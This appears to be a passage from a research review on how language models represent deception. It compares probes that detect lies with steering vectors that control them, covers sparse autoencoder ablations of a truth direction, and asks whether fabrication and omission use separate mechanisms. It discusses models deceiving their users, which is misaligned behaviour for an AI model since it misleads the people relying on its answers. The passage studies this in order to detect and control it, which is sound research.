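Luikham's most effective steering directions came from the last token of the prompt. At that token, a probe trained and tested on spontaneous deception had an AUROC of only 0.60. The instructed and spontaneous directions were also nearly perpendicular there, with cosines of 0.05 for fabrication and 0.01 for omission. These cosines are for layer 35, just above the steered layers, so the steering vectors may have been more alike.

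Luikham scaled every direction to a standard length before adding it, which can turn a slight natural difference into a large push. This could explain how a direction can control deception at a point where deception is hardly readable. Although a push along this direction changes the reply, the model's activations may not normally move that far along it when the model deceives.

Directions taken from the replies may also steer badly because they carry information about wording. When Luikham subtracted them, the model's perplexity on ordinary text (a measure of how badly it predicts the next word) rose from 4.8 to between 14 and 65. Subtracting directions taken from the prompt raised it only to between 7 and 9.

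The method used to find a direction also affects how well it works for detection and steering. In *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, Bajwa and Poesio (2026) compared logistic regression with the difference of means in Llama 3.1 8B. For deception, logistic regression gave the better detector and the difference of means gave the better steering vector. The pattern was reversed for sycophancy, and they attribute this reversal partly to the data.

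The result for deception would be unsurprising even if the model had only one deception direction. Suppose lying shifts activations by δ, and Σ describes how activations vary within each group. If that variation follows a bell curve and is the same for lies and honest answers, the best linear detector has the weights

w = Σ⁻¹δ

If δ = (3, 1) and the two numbers vary independently with variances of 100 and 1, the best detector is (0.03, 1), because the first number is too noisy to be much use. Its cosine similarity with δ is only 0.34. A researcher should therefore add (3, 1) to reproduce the effect of lying but project onto (0.03, 1) to detect it, even though lying has a single effect on the activations.

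This probably doesn't fully explain some gaps between reading and steering. *Perfect Detection, Failed Control* (2026) reports that a direction separating real from invented entities had an AUROC of 1 but barely affected whether the model refused to answer. Its cosine with the direction that did control refusal was between 0.12 and 0.20 in four models. Rotating the detecting direction by 15 degrees towards the controlling one raised the rate of one type of refusal from 13% to 60%. The rotated direction still had a cosine of 0.97 with the original, so two almost identical directions can have very different effects. These experiments concern hallucination, though, and refusing to answer is a separate behaviour from recognising an invented name.

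### Which parts of a truth direction affect the answer

In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) studied a single direction, the general truth direction t_G in Gemma 2 9B, with a prompt telling the model to judge factual statements incorrectly. They took 16,384 features from a sparse autoencoder, the kind of network that Long and colleagues used, and ranked them twice, first by how closely each feature's direction aligned with t_G, and then by how sensitive the model's preference for "True" over "False" was to a small change in the feature.

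Most of the features closest to the probe were not among those to which the answer was most sensitive. The two rankings shared 2 of their top 16 features and 22 of their top 200, and the overlap stayed between 11 and 14% at every size tested. That overlap is far more than chance, which would give about 2 shared features in the top 200.

Tiwari and colleagues then removed 16 features at a time and counted how many answers changed.

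| Features removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|
| Closest to the truth direction | 6.1% |
| Highest sensitivity | 5.4% |
| High in both rankings | 12.1% |
| Chosen by alignment and activity together | 17.6% |
| Random | 0.8% |

Removing the whole truth direction changed 18.1% of answers, so the small overlap doesn't mean that the model ignores the direction. The features ranked by sensitivity changed slightly fewer answers than those most aligned with the probe, so the overlap compares two rather poor guides to what drives behaviour. Alignment is a poor guide because it ignores how active a feature is. A feature with activity f and direction d contributes f(w·d) to the score of a probe with direction w, so a perfectly aligned feature that is never active contributes nothing. Taking activity into account recovered nearly the full effect.

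The evidence about lying is weaker. In a test with 800 statements, the model answered "True" to 710 before any features were removed, and about 40% of its answers were correct. A model that consistently lied would almost never have been correct. Removing the 16 features that ranked high both ways changed 86 answers from "True" to "False" and 4 from "False" to "True", and accuracy fell to 33%. Tiwari and colleagues acknowledge that this did not restore honesty. The model answered "True" less often, but it isn't clear that removing the features affected deception.

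### What steering can say about the number of directions

Counting the directions that steer a model's behaviour does not show how many directions matter, because many different directions can produce the same change. Adding a small vector v to an activation changes the model's preference for a deceptive answer over an honest one by about g·v, where g measures how sensitive the preference is to each number in the activation. If g = (1, 1, 0), equal small pushes along (1, 0, 0) and (0, 1, 0) have about the same effect, even though the two directions are perpendicular. A small push along (0, 0, 1) has almost no effect, but a probe could still detect lies along that direction if the activations for lies and honest answers differed along it.

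The nearly perpendicular steering directions in Luikham's experiment are therefore not evidence of two mechanisms for deception. The success of one direction in both settings also doesn't show that there is only one mechanism, because steering along that direction could affect two different mechanisms.

Selective effects are more informative. If one direction changed fabrication but not omission, and another did the reverse, the model would probably have at least partly separate mechanisms for them. Steering has separated sycophantic agreement from praise in this way, but results conflict for different kinds of lies. *Can LLMs Lie?* reports that distinct directions control white lies, malicious lies, lies by omission and lies by commission. Glover built separate directions for concealment, falsehood and playing things down, and found that each reduced deception but none controlled its own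 kind independently of the others.

The findings may conflict partly because some datasets separate the kinds of deception more clearly than others. A reply that plays down an error rate usually also conceals the true figure, so the directions for playing down and concealing will be similar whatever the model's internal structure. Luikham's fabrications and omissions are more clearly distinct, but the published steering results cover each direction's effect only on its own kind of deception, so they don't show whether steering along the fabrication direction also makes the model omit more.
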